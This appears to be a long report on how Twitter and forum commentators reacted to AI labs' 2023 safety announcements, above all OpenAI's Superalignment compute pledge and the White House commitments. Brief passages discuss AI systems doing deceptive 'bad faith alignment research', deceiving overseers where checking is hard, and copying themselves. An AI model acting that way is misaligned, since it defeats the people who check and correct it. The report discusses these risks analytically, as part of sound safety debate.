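# How Twitter Reacted to AI Labs' Safety Announcements in 2023

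## The five announcements and the people who argued about them

Between July and December 2023, the companies building the most powerful AI systems made five public announcements about safety. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made two on its own, and Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, made one. The other two were joint. Seven companies made promises to the White House, and five days later four of them set up an industry body. People on Twitter praised, doubted and attacked all five announcements.

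The companies were under pressure to say something about safety. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022. In March 2023 an open letter called for AI developers to pause the training of their largest models for six months, and *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) puts its signatures at over 30,000. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After that, the companies could hardly avoid the question of what they planned to do about the risk.

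Two terms recur in their answers. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time.

- 5 July: in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised a new team, and 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, to solve within four years the problem of aligning AI much smarter than humans.
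- 21 July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary promises, from security testing before release to research on bias and privacy, which appear in full in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
- 26 July: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body which, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), would advance safety research and share what it learned with governments and others.
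- 19 September: Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which demands stricter safeguards as models grow more dangerous and implies a pause in training if the safeguards fall behind.
- 18 December: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models from "low" to "critical" risk and ruled out releasing any that still scored above "medium" once its safeguards were in place.

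None of this was law. The White House promises did not apply to products then on sale. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that the July text covered only models more powerful than the existing industry frontier.

### Why the argument happened on Twitter

Jan Leike, who was to lead OpenAI's new team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced it in a Twitter thread and on the company's website. The next day, the trade publication AIwire published *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), using two of Leike's tweets as source material. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, asked Leike on Twitter how the team would know if it was failing. Leike answered him, then answered a follow-up from the pseudonymous user payraw.eth. It is hard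 to think of another place in 2023 where the three could have had that exchange in public.

The same thing happened with more technical disputes. In the week of the White House promises, the computer scientist Matei Zaharia tweeted that the accuracy of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% on a test of recognising prime numbers. An OpenAI vice-president, Peter Welinder, had already denied on Twitter that the model was getting dumber. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, criticised the study because its test contained only primes, so a model that always said "prime" would score perfectly. Zaharia replied to him. People on Twitter could follow the experts' exchange, but other users had meanwhile passed the headline number around as fact.

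Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X in late July 2023, between the White House promises and the launch of the Forum. This report uses "Twitter" for the whole period.

### Who reacted

Commentators at the time tended to describe two camps, one worried about extinction and the other about harms already happening. *Views on AI aren't binary*, published in the same month as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, calls this a false binary that media coverage, open letters and social media posts had made more prominent. The reactions to the five announcements don't fit into just two camps.

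The people worried about extinction read the announcements most closely, and they disagreed among themselves. Some favoured working with the labs. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz told readers doing capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful rather than safer) that the new team was an excellent chance to switch, though he ranked a British government taskforce above it. Others wanted a pause and thought the labs' safety teams got in the way of one. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the worried gathered, a commenter on the post *Beware safety-washing* complained that people like them had been "far too placated" by such teams and should push for a moratorium. The titles of forum posts about Anthropic's policy that autumn show the same split. GreaterWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies*, an index of posts from the forum LessWrong, lists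 "RSPs are pauses done right" on 14 October and "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong" on 25 October.

AI ethics critics prioritized the present harms of bias, worker exploitation, and the concentration of power in a few firms. Many of them regarded talk of extinction as a distraction, so they thought a team devoted to superintelligence was addressing the wrong problem. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a forum post that questions whether any such distraction took place, quotes the scholar Lauren Goodlad making the complaint in October 2023 and Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, making much the same one in November. Clegg was an awkward ally because Meta was one of the companies the ethics critics wanted to restrain.

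Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was a Twitter movement in favour of faster AI development and against most restrictions on it. The Independent spoke to Malcolm Collins, who had hoped to find allies there but found only a loose network of people posting memes and essays, with no conferences, meetings or foundations. The movement had a wealthy supporter in the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to DT Next's *The Automation Race*, he put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile and named two of the movement's pseudonymous accounts as "patron saints" in a manifesto in October 2023. Opponents disagreed about how much the movement mattered. One contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, another forum discussion, thought it had achieved little concretely but was somewhat influential on Twitter, "at least around their little subculture".

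Open-source advocates and e/acc were overlapping but distinct groups. Open-source advocates wanted developers to publish model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run and modify it. Meta had done this with Llama 2 three days before it signed the White House promises, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was a prominent open-source advocate. The announcements affected this group directly, since the White House text calls weights "the most essential part of an AI system" and commits the companies to guarding unreleased ones.

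People disagreed about how to divide these groups. Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* places the ideologies on an imaginary map five feet square. Accelerationism and effective altruism, the movement to which many of the worried belonged, are about an inch apart on it, and AI ethics is some three feet from both. Few accelerationists or effective altruists would have agreed with that placement, since they spent so much time attacking each other.

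Leike, Welinder and other employees also posted under their own names, in a tone between personal and official. Readers could not always tell whether a tweet was a company commitment or only one employee's hope.

### Three charges inside one word

Safety-washing means presenting an organisation as careful about AI risk to gain trust or avoid regulation, without a matching change in conduct. Scholl (2022) proposed the word by analogy with greenwashing in *Safetywashing*, posted on LessWrong a year before the first announcement. His opening example was the oil company Chevron, which keeps a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and has spent many millions advertising it. A commenter replied that people in AI ethics had already been using the term in 2018, mostly on Twitter, so both of the supposed camps had used it.

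*Beware safety-washing* lists typical tactics, one of which is to start or enlarge a safety team and feature it in the media while giving it little power. Sceptics would suspect OpenAI of something close to this in July 2023. The best objection to the term comes from a commenter on the post, who pointed out that outsiders can measure a firm's carbon emissions, whereas nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety, so "safety-washing" could be used to attack anyone who prefers a different approach. The post's author largely accepted this. But the objection applies only to some uses of the word, because people don't need a theory of AI safety to ask whether a company did what it said it would do.

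It helps to pull apart three complaints that people made under this one heading.

Insincerity is the complaint that the company does not intend to keep its promise. The evidence has to come from what the company does later, and even a broken promise doesn't prove insincerity, because executives who meant what they said can lose a budget fight a year later.

Inadequacy is the complaint that the promise would not be enough even if the company kept it in full. Mowshowitz, for example, called OpenAI's July pledge "a real and meaningful commitment" but in the next paragraph declared himself "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan it was meant to support. EPIC, an American privacy group, made the legal version of the complaint in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), arguing that voluntary promises were not enough without some means of holding the companies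 to account. In these arguments, neither Mowshowitz nor EPIC questioned anyone's motives or accused anyone of lying.

The remaining complaint is that the promises, whatever they are worth, serve to head off laws or to shape them. In the Fortune article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) described the newly launched Frontier Model Forum as what might be "the first true A.I. lobby". The complaint combines two suspicions. One is that the companies wanted no rules and offered promises instead. The other is regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for instance by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. An ethics critic would more naturally suspect the first and an open-source advocate the second. These suspicions attribute opposite aims to the companies, although a company might well prefer no rules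 and settle for rules it had helped to write.

Stanusch and Rogers (2026) make an academic version of the regulation complaint in *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*. They use the word "preclusion" for the way the AI industry admits that a problem exists and then presents itself as best suited to solve it, which weakens outside criticism. On this account, a company could publish a good plan, mean every word of it, and still gain from having written the standard.

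### When a promise is evidence

The usual way to judge a company's sincerity on the day of an announcement is to look for a costly signal, an act that an insincere company would not take. In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in a brief whose co-authors included Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down.

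A little algebra shows what this requires. Suppose a company gains B in public trust by making a promise, and that keeping the promise costs it k. If it breaks the promise, outsiders find out with probability p, and it then loses L. A company with no intention of keeping its word will still give it whenever B is larger than pL, the expected loss. The promise separates the sincere from the insincere only when k < B < pL: worth making for those who will keep it, and a bad bet for those who won't. (A company that cares about safety for its own sake can bear a higher k.)

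The weak point in 2023 was verification. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power but didn't say in the announcement how much it had, so outsiders had no figure to check against. A lab faces almost no penalty for breaking a promise that nobody can verify, however grand the wording, and game theorists call such promises "cheap talk".

CSET sorts costly signals into four types, according to when the sender incurs the cost. "Tying hands" means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. Sunk costs are built in from the start. Instalment costs are incurred repeatedly in the future. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them, for example by investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret. Most of what the labs announced was hand-tying. The compute pledge would have been an instalment cost if outsiders had been able to observe the instalments.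 Anthropic's policy tied the company's hands somewhat more than a blog post would, because changes needed board approval, but Anthropic also called the commitments its "current best guess" and said it expected to revise them.

### What survives of the reaction

Many of the tweets are known today through Mowshowitz's newsletters, which reproduce whole threads with names attached, including Leike's announcement thread and Yudkowsky's question to him. The newsletters are good evidence of what people tweeted but poor evidence of how many others agreed, because Mowshowitz is a participant who openly and firmly sides with those who fear extinction. In the contents list of his *AI #22*, which covers the White House promises and the Frontier Model Forum, the section for people less worried than he is has the subtitle "You monsters." He also described his sample of opinions about OpenAI's alignment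 plan, gathered from people who take the problem seriously, as "obviously biased".

Forum posts have survived better than tweets. GreaterWrong's index lists the date, score and number of comments for each post about scaling policies, so the order of that debate is easy to reconstruct. This has probably distorted memory a little, since people now repeat remarks from forums and press interviews as "what Twitter said". For example, Leike made his most detailed defence of OpenAI's approach in the comments on LessWrong.

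Researchers might have filled the gap by collecting tweets in bulk, but this became harder during 2023. Shaping AI's *Twitter analysis of selected AI controversies* (2023) describes how a University of Warwick team used Twitter's academic interface to search the entire archive for earlier disputes about AI. The page, dated March 2023, warns that the interface was about to close following Musk's takeover. Stanusch and Rogers, who studied events of that November, had to open new accounts and use a browser extension to scrape what the site showed them.

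No published study seems to have counted or sampled the tweets about any of the five announcements. Zhang's *Twitter dreams of AI* analysed about 900,000 tweets, all from 2021. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) covers the four weeks around the pause letter and stops on 12 April 2023. Stanusch and Rogers come closest. Their Twitter collection runs from 16 November 2023 to 7 January 2024, which includes the day OpenAI announced its Preparedness Framework, but they searched for posts about the firing and rehiring of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *AI Discourse Analyzed*, a later attempt to map the whole conversation, expanded its network from roughly 50 hand-picked accounts.

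Looking back at which tweets did well doesn't solve this problem either. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) compares 763 tweets about AI and job losses, and finds that posts from the side of capital got between 3.12 and 4.18 times the average amplification of posts from the side of labour. The ratio was still 2.69 after adjusting for follower numbers, and the same comparison on Reddit showed no such gap. Layoffs are a different subject and 763 tweets is a small sample, so the ratios don't carry over to arguments about safety. But there too, the most visible tweets are not a fair sample of what people on Twitter thought, so any claim that "most of Twitter believed" something about these five announcements is a guess.

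## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its 20 percent compute pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning AI much smarter than humans. Compute is computing power, which in practice means time on specialised chips. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the announcement, admitted that they did not yet have a solution. Developers at the time aligned their models by having people rate the models' answers and training on the ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But people can't reliably rate the work of something much smarter than they are.

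The team planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of compute, so that it could work out how to align its successors. To make that system trustworthy first, they would use AI to help people check AI's work (scalable oversight) and study whether good behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't (generalisation). They would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model (interpretability). They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. In the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike compared this to hiring someone to get into your building and shake your hand. If they succeed, you learn about the security failure without losing anything.

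### What "secured to date" meant

Leike told the podcast 80,000 Hours in August 2023 that the 20% applied to the compute OpenAI could already use plus whatever it had on order, not to everything it would ever own. Others soon described the pledge less precisely. The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if the pledge included a share of four years of purchases.

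A hypothetical example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose a company owns or has ordered enough chips to do 100 units of computing a year, and its capacity then doubles annually. Over four years it does 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 in all. A fifth of that total would give the safety researchers 300 units. A fifth of the starting capacity each year would give them 80 units, about 5% of the total. A fifth of the first year's computing, spread over all four years, would give them 20 units, or about 1.3%.

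A source later told Fortune that nobody ever explained to the Superalignment team what the 20% compute pledge meant (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It might have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

Even so, the pledge was large by the field's standards. Leike tweeted that it was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total. A sceptical 80,000 Hours listener asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities by much more. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with earlier investment in alignment, and that this had increased well over threefold. Mowshowitz noticed the qualifier "to date" but still thought the amount was far above what anyone had expected.

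### Praise, and a demand

Many of the first tweets that Mowshowitz collected were positive. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, tweeted that people who disagree about the risk from superhuman AI "can nevertheless agree that this is a good thing". Liron Shapira, a startup founder, called the pledge "more than any competitor is doing". He also noted that OpenAI had voluntarily exposed itself to accusations of failing its own standard.

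Nat McAleese, a member of the new team, tweeted, "Yes, this is the notkilleveryoneism team." The word is Twitter slang for safety work aimed at preventing extinction rather than lesser harms such as rude chatbots. McAleese added that a fifth of OpenAI's compute was an enormous number of chips per person. Leike told 80,000 Hours that this was the wrong way to count, because the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and other OpenAI staff might use much of it. Sharing the compute was sensible for a research programme, but it made the pledge even harder for outsiders to check.

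Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wanted OpenAI to make a binding commitment to abandon capabilities research if it had not solved alignment within four years. Without one, he tweeted, "all your safety talk is just vacuous PR". Shapira agreed that such a commitment was "the obvious sane thing". Later that month Shapira, who had applauded the pledge, published an opinion piece in The Information headlined "OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead".

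Mowshowitz thought Miller's charge was overstated. He reasoned that OpenAI presumably wouldn't build superintelligence while its alignment team was still failing, so the announcement strongly implied a halt. He also worried that a binding promise would make it easier for OpenAI to fool itself into thinking that the team had succeeded. When asked on AXRP what would happen if the team missed its goal, Leike said that "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal", and that OpenAI might then try to buy time or change its approach. He conceded that this was "a pretty high-level answer". His answer falls well short of what Miller wanted, since a company can report a failure and still continue its work.

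### Would OpenAI have spent the money anyway?

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, tweeted that people often ask whether OpenAI is paying lip service, and that "this specific commitment of resources is a strong signal". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted it. He argued that AI companies need to steer their models better to sell them, so the spending made commercial sense whatever OpenAI believed about extinction. If so, the pledge did not show that OpenAI was sincere, because an insincere company would have made it too.

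Ladish agreed that OpenAI would be giving up nothing if the team did ordinary RLHF under a grander name, but he expected it to work on scalable oversight and other things whose short-term value was less clear. Habryka said he would bet that the work would look "pretty immediately economically useful". Ladish suggested asking Leike, who joined the thread. Leike wrote that most of the work, such as interpretability and generalisation, probably wouldn't be useful right away. Some of it would be, he said, and he wouldn't go out of his way to avoid that. Habryka was glad to hear this but replied, "I don't currently have the trust to take you at your word".

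Leike gave Habryka's premise some support. On AXRP he observed that RLHF had made models much more valuable commercially, which gave the labs a reason to fund research of that kind. But this doesn't fully support Habryka's argument, because some alignment research can be profitable even if devoting a fifth of the company's chips to it is not. The pledge would start to hurt OpenAI commercially when a product team wanted the same chips, and in July 2023 nobody outside the company knew what it would do then.

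### Whether the plan was to build AGI first

Others criticized the research plan. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as capable as a person at most mental work, and an automated researcher sounded a lot like one. Emmett Shear, a Twitch co-founder who would briefly serve as OpenAI's interim chief executive that November, joked on Twitter that the answer to the danger of more capable AI was apparently "to accelerate building more capable AI", though in the same tweet he called it "actually not a bad approach". Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, asked whether the automated researcher wasn't "basically the same as building AGI, which is just capabilities", and why the team didn't work directly on oversight and testing. Brian Chau replied that OpenAI was assuming AI would soon improve itself anyway, so it had better do alignment research along the way.

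Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, summarised the plan in a tweet as "build AGI in 4 years and then tell it to solve alignment". He made the argument more carefully to Reuters: "You have to solve alignment before you build human-level intelligence", because otherwise you won't control what you have built. Leike replied on Twitter that alignment is not binary, and that it is much easier to align a roughly human-level system well enough to help with the research than to solve alignment once and for all. Leahy called this "a sensible point" and asked how OpenAI would make sure the system was human-level and no more.

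Leahy tweeted that he expected it to be common knowledge that the Superalignment plan would not work. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, objected that this was not common knowledge even among alignment researchers. Leahy later explained that he had meant something closer to common sense.

Leike gave his fullest defence of the plan in a long comment on Mowshowitz's newsletter rather than on Twitter. He denied that his team would build the automated researcher. He wrote that others would automate AI research regardless, and that his job was to have the alignment methods ready when they did. Ladish had already objected to this argument in an earlier post, saying that something isn't fine just because it will happen anyway. On whether AI could reach human level and stop there, Leike pointed out that language models were moving fairly slowly through the human range. He put GPT-4 at about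 the level of a well-read undergraduate, better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and expected a period in which models would be useful for alignment research without being far more capable than humans.

Leike also compared the plan to the way programmers build compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run. He argued that it would be insane to write a modern compiler directly in machine instructions. Programmers write a minimal one that way, use it to compile a better one, and repeat the process, and he noted that nobody calls this circular. Mowshowitz had compared the plan to a game of telephone, in which humans align one system, that system aligns the next, and the errors pile up. Leike answered that if an AI suggests a better training method and people use it to train a new model, people are still doing the aligning.

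The compiler analogy answers the charge of circularity but not Leahy's charge of danger, because a bad minimal compiler only produces programs that don't work. Leike acknowledged this danger in the same comment, writing that "bad faith alignment research" was one way for an AI to gain undue power. The plan therefore depended on people being able to check the research. Leike had long argued that checking work is easier than producing it. Mowshowitz replied that the average case is irrelevant, since a deceptive system would do its damage where checking is hard. Chess players can see at once who has won a finished game, but they may not be able to tell who is winning a game in progress. Alignment research probably includes both problems that are easy to check and problems that are hard to check.

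### Whether anyone can "solve" alignment

Meta's Yann LeCun objected to the goal itself, tweeting that "one cannot just 'solve the AI alignment problem'", let alone in four years. He argued that nobody had solved the safety of turbojets, cars or rockets either, and that engineers had made them reliable by continuously refining them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took extinction risk seriously, strongly agreed that there was no single problem to solve once and for all. She added that an aligned system could still do catastrophic harm if its designers misused it or somebody stole it. But she tweeted that progress could be "scary fast" and that "we might not have the luxury of taking it step by step".

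They disagree mainly about what the first serious failure would be like. Engineers could refine turbojets because they could learn from a crash what was wrong and were still alive to fix it. LeCun's method works if AI systems fail in the same way, but not if an early failure is both hard to see and impossible to recover from. In that case, somebody has to do the work in advance, even though that is hard.

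The text of OpenAI's announcement was a little closer to LeCun's view than its headline was. OpenAI said its goal was to solve the "core technical challenges", and it defined success in a footnote partly as having evidence that convinces the machine learning and safety community. On the AXRP podcast, Leike distinguished this technical problem from the question of whose values an AI should follow, which he thought society also had to answer.

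Mowshowitz's collection includes neither the AI ethics critics' argument that the team was working on the wrong problem nor the accelerationists' argument against restraint. Both groups may well have tweeted about the team, since his collection isn't a representative sample of Twitter. OpenAI had expected the ethics complaint, and its announcement listed bias, discrimination and disinformation among the risks it would keep working on separately.

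### How anyone would notice failure

When Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how the team would know if it was failing, Leike listed three things to watch: progress on each part of the research plan, how well GPT-5's alignment went, and how fast the technology was developing.

Mowshowitz thought it "fatal" to judge progress by GPT-5, since the team existed because methods that work on current models might fail on much smarter ones. Leike replied in his newsletter comment that it depends on what you infer from the results. He argued that any method for aligning a human-level researcher has to work on some weaker system first, and that GPT-5 was a good candidate. His point is fair, and failure on GPT-5 would have been bad news for the plan, but Yudkowsky would have learned very little from success.

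Leike also told AXRP that after two years the team should know which techniques it would use on the automated researcher, and that after three it should have mostly finished that system. His biggest worry was that a lab might not know how aligned its model was. He imagined experts who were still uneasy about a system while each week of delay cost the company a billion dollars. So he wanted outside auditors, and he volunteered that his own team was unsuited to the job because it was not independent of OpenAI.

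Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, gave about a 15% chance that the team would judge its own project a success. Mowshowitz bet against it, which moved the price by one percentage point, but he thought a real 15% chance of success would be wonderful. He called his bet partly a compliment, because he trusted the team not to fool itself into declaring victory.

Nearly all of this argument took for granted that the researchers would get the compute.

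### The compute that never came

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and Sutskever voted in favour. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never went back to work, according to Kahn. In December the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. The following May, Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns*.

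The LessWrong post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024) preserves much of the blunter Twitter thread that Leike wrote on 17 May. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Over the past years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people.

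Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied on Twitter the next day. They thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as the stakes rose with each model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about how to make future ones safe. Kahn's account of their reply contains no answer about the missing compute.

On 21 May Kahn reported, citing half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets quarterly, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. Five sources thought the team had more difficulty getting compute after the November crisis, when it lost Sutskever's influence, while one said the problem had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

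Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026) quotes an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in which four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of it was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for profitable work, but OpenAI disputes this.

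A share of 1% or 2% is consistent with the loosest reading of the pledge, in which most of the compute would arrive in the fourth year. But OpenAI closed the team in the first year, and in her reported answer, Murati did not say that the chips were still coming.

Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about whether OpenAI had ever meant to keep the pledge. One called it safety-washing. Another thought a faction that cared about safety had won a real concession and then lost power, arguing that a company interested only in its image would have courted policymakers, most of whom had never heard of superalignment. Leike later told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool", a motive neither commenter mentioned. OpenAI needed researchers who cared about extinction, and those researchers had certainly heard of superalignment. This motive makes the cynical reading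 more plausible but doesn't prove it, since a sincere promise would also have kept people from leaving.

Holmes took a kinder view of the reorganisation in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, noting that OpenAI had moved the researchers into its wider research arm "rather than keep them cloistered", but granting that critics had good reason for scepticism. Whatever its merits, the new structure doesn't explain the missing compute.

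### Who was right

Habryka's distrust was the best justified of these reactions, though his specific prediction did not hold up. He expected the team to do commercially useful work, but its best-known paper was on generalisation, which Leike had named as the sort of research that probably wouldn't bring quick benefits. Ladish was closer on that point, but he had also called the commitment of resources a strong signal, and OpenAI never committed the resources. Shapira was right that the company had made itself vulnerable. Without a number in the announcement, Kahn would have had no broken promise to report. Even then, the public learned of it only because people who feared for their jobs or their shares talked to a reporter.

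The team's end is almost no evidence about whether the plan could have worked. The team never got far enough to test the objections of Leahy, Shear and Belrose, which were about what would happen as OpenAI built a human-level researcher. It didn't test LeCun's claim that nobody can solve alignment in four years either, because a team that lacks its promised compute and then loses both its leaders would fail even at an easy problem. The Manifold traders were betting on what the team would conclude, and the team no longer exists.

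Miller's deadline has not arrived, since the four years run until July 2027. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The 20% in that title is the extra compute used by a new monitoring system and is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. Miller had asked OpenAI to give up capabilities research altogether, which is much more than a partial pause.

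## The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

On 21 July 2023, sixteen days after OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, seven companies made eight promises at the White House. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would:

1. have staff and outside experts try to make new models do harm before release, which the industry calls red-teaming
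2. share information about risks with each other and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks
6. publish what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for
7. prioritise research on social harms such as bias and loss of privacy
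8. develop and deploy frontier AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer

The promises carried no penalties, and the companies intended to keep them only until regulations on the same issues came into force. Five of the promises (1, 3, 4, 5 and 6) covered only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which in July meant GPT-4 and its rivals. It was unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day a company released its next model. If it meant the day of release, the promises would never require a company that stayed slightly behind the leader to test its models. Eight more companies signed in September, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* records that the White House then changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

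As part of the second commitment, the companies agreed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that Amazon, Inflection and Meta were missing.

The Forum was to identify good safety practices, coordinate research and build a public library of tests for frontier models. The joint announcement, as published by OpenAI, is much vaguer about how the Forum would do this than about the goals themselves. The four founders would set up an advisory board "over the coming months" and establish a charter, a governance structure and funding, but they gave no budget and named no staff. Members had to be deploying frontier models, which the Forum defined as models that exceed the most advanced existing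 ones. Read literally, no company could meet that requirement, because no deployed model can exceed the most advanced existing one.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter that the announcement was exactly what you would want to hear and "also not distinguishable from cheap talk". He called the part about how the Forum would work a generic description of how such organisations work. Some details came three months later, when the founders appointed Chris Meserole as executive director and announced a $10 million fund for safety research, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023).

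### A good list with a step missing

Mowshowitz was much happier with the White House commitments, which he called "Insanely great" for a government announcement. He considered six of them very good, one to have "a slightly worrisome emphasis" and one to be empty talk.

He was especially pleased that the list of dangers to test for included models copying themselves and controlling physical systems. He granted that companies might have paid outsiders to find flaws anyway, but thought it would help to have this on a checklist they had to answer to the White House for. He worried about the emphasis of the seventh promise, on bias and privacy. He didn't mind companies putting such research ahead of sales, as long as they didn't put it ahead of preventing extinction. He also noted that watermarking could have the side effect of helping companies build more powerful models, by letting them keep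 AI-generated material out of their training data.

He told readers not to "sleep on" the promise to protect model weights, arguing that it laid the groundwork for telling Meta that it could not publish them. That was optimistic, because the companies had agreed to release weights only when they intended to, and Meta had intended to release Llama 2. Ee and O'Brien observed that the promises did not address how a company should decide whether to publish a model. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* reported that somebody had published an "uncensored" version of Llama 2 within a week of its release.

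The Center, a nonprofit that had organised the extinction statement in May, still supported the promises, calling them "timely and technically well-informed". Its main reservation was that the companies had promised to look for dangers but not to do anything specific if they found them. They had not agreed on a "red line", a level of dangerous capability at which they would refuse to release a model. Jeffrey Ladish, who had called OpenAI's compute pledge a strong signal, shared this reservation. According to Mowshowitz, he thought the promises were a great start but wanted the companies to commit in advance to a sensible response if testers found a capability that threatened human existence. Ee and O'Brien added that nothing even required a company to show the test results to the executives who decided whether to release a model.

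This was a serious omission, because a company could run every test on the list, find that its model helped people make biological weapons, publish a report and still release the model without breaking its commitments. Anthropic's scaling policy in September was more specific about what should happen after a bad result.

Neither document mentioned extinction. The omission is odd in the Forum's case, since leaders from three of its four founding companies had signed the Center's statement two months earlier. Mowshowitz found the Forum's omission "concerning". He was less concerned about the omission from the White House promise to publish reports on new models, because he thought no company should release a model with a known risk of extinction.

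### Whether a weak measure uses up the demand for a strong one

The economist Robin Hanson expected the promises to discourage further action. Mowshowitz paraphrases his argument as saying that people felt something had to be done, the promises were something, and now they had done it. If this is right, people who want a strong measure can be worse off with a weak one than with none.

Mowshowitz replied that this is not how it works. He thought the argument reflected Hanson's own view that nothing needed to be done except satisfy the urge to act. He also noted that the White House had said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. The White House called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

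Mowshowitz was right about the executive order. President Biden signed one that October, and it placed some mandatory requirements on AI developers. President Trump later rescinded it, but nobody withdrew the voluntary promises.

It is harder to say whether the promises took pressure off Congress, but there was little significant legislation for them to displace. In the same newsletter, Mowshowitz reviewed the AI bills then before Congress and found that most would commission reports, require training or forbid things of little importance. Hanson's argument would be more worrying if a strong bill had been close to passing that summer.

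Oliver Habryka, who had doubted OpenAI's compute pledge, objected to the eighth promise in a forum comment. He read it as a commitment to build frontier models, the promise he least wanted companies to make. He didn't expect it to matter much, because the other seven were so vague that any company wanting to slow down could say it needed the time to fulfill them. But he wanted public commitments to slow down, and he thought the White House had missed a chance to get some.

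Another commenter answered that detecting cancer early doesn't require a frightening general-purpose agent. That is true, but the companies had promised to develop and deploy "frontier AI systems" for the purpose, so the text favours Habryka's reading. Mowshowitz dismissed the eighth promise as meaningless, since the companies were going to do these things anyway if they could do them safely. The promise probably changed nobody's plans, but it shows that the White House was not asking anyone to stop.

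### Avoiding the rules or writing them

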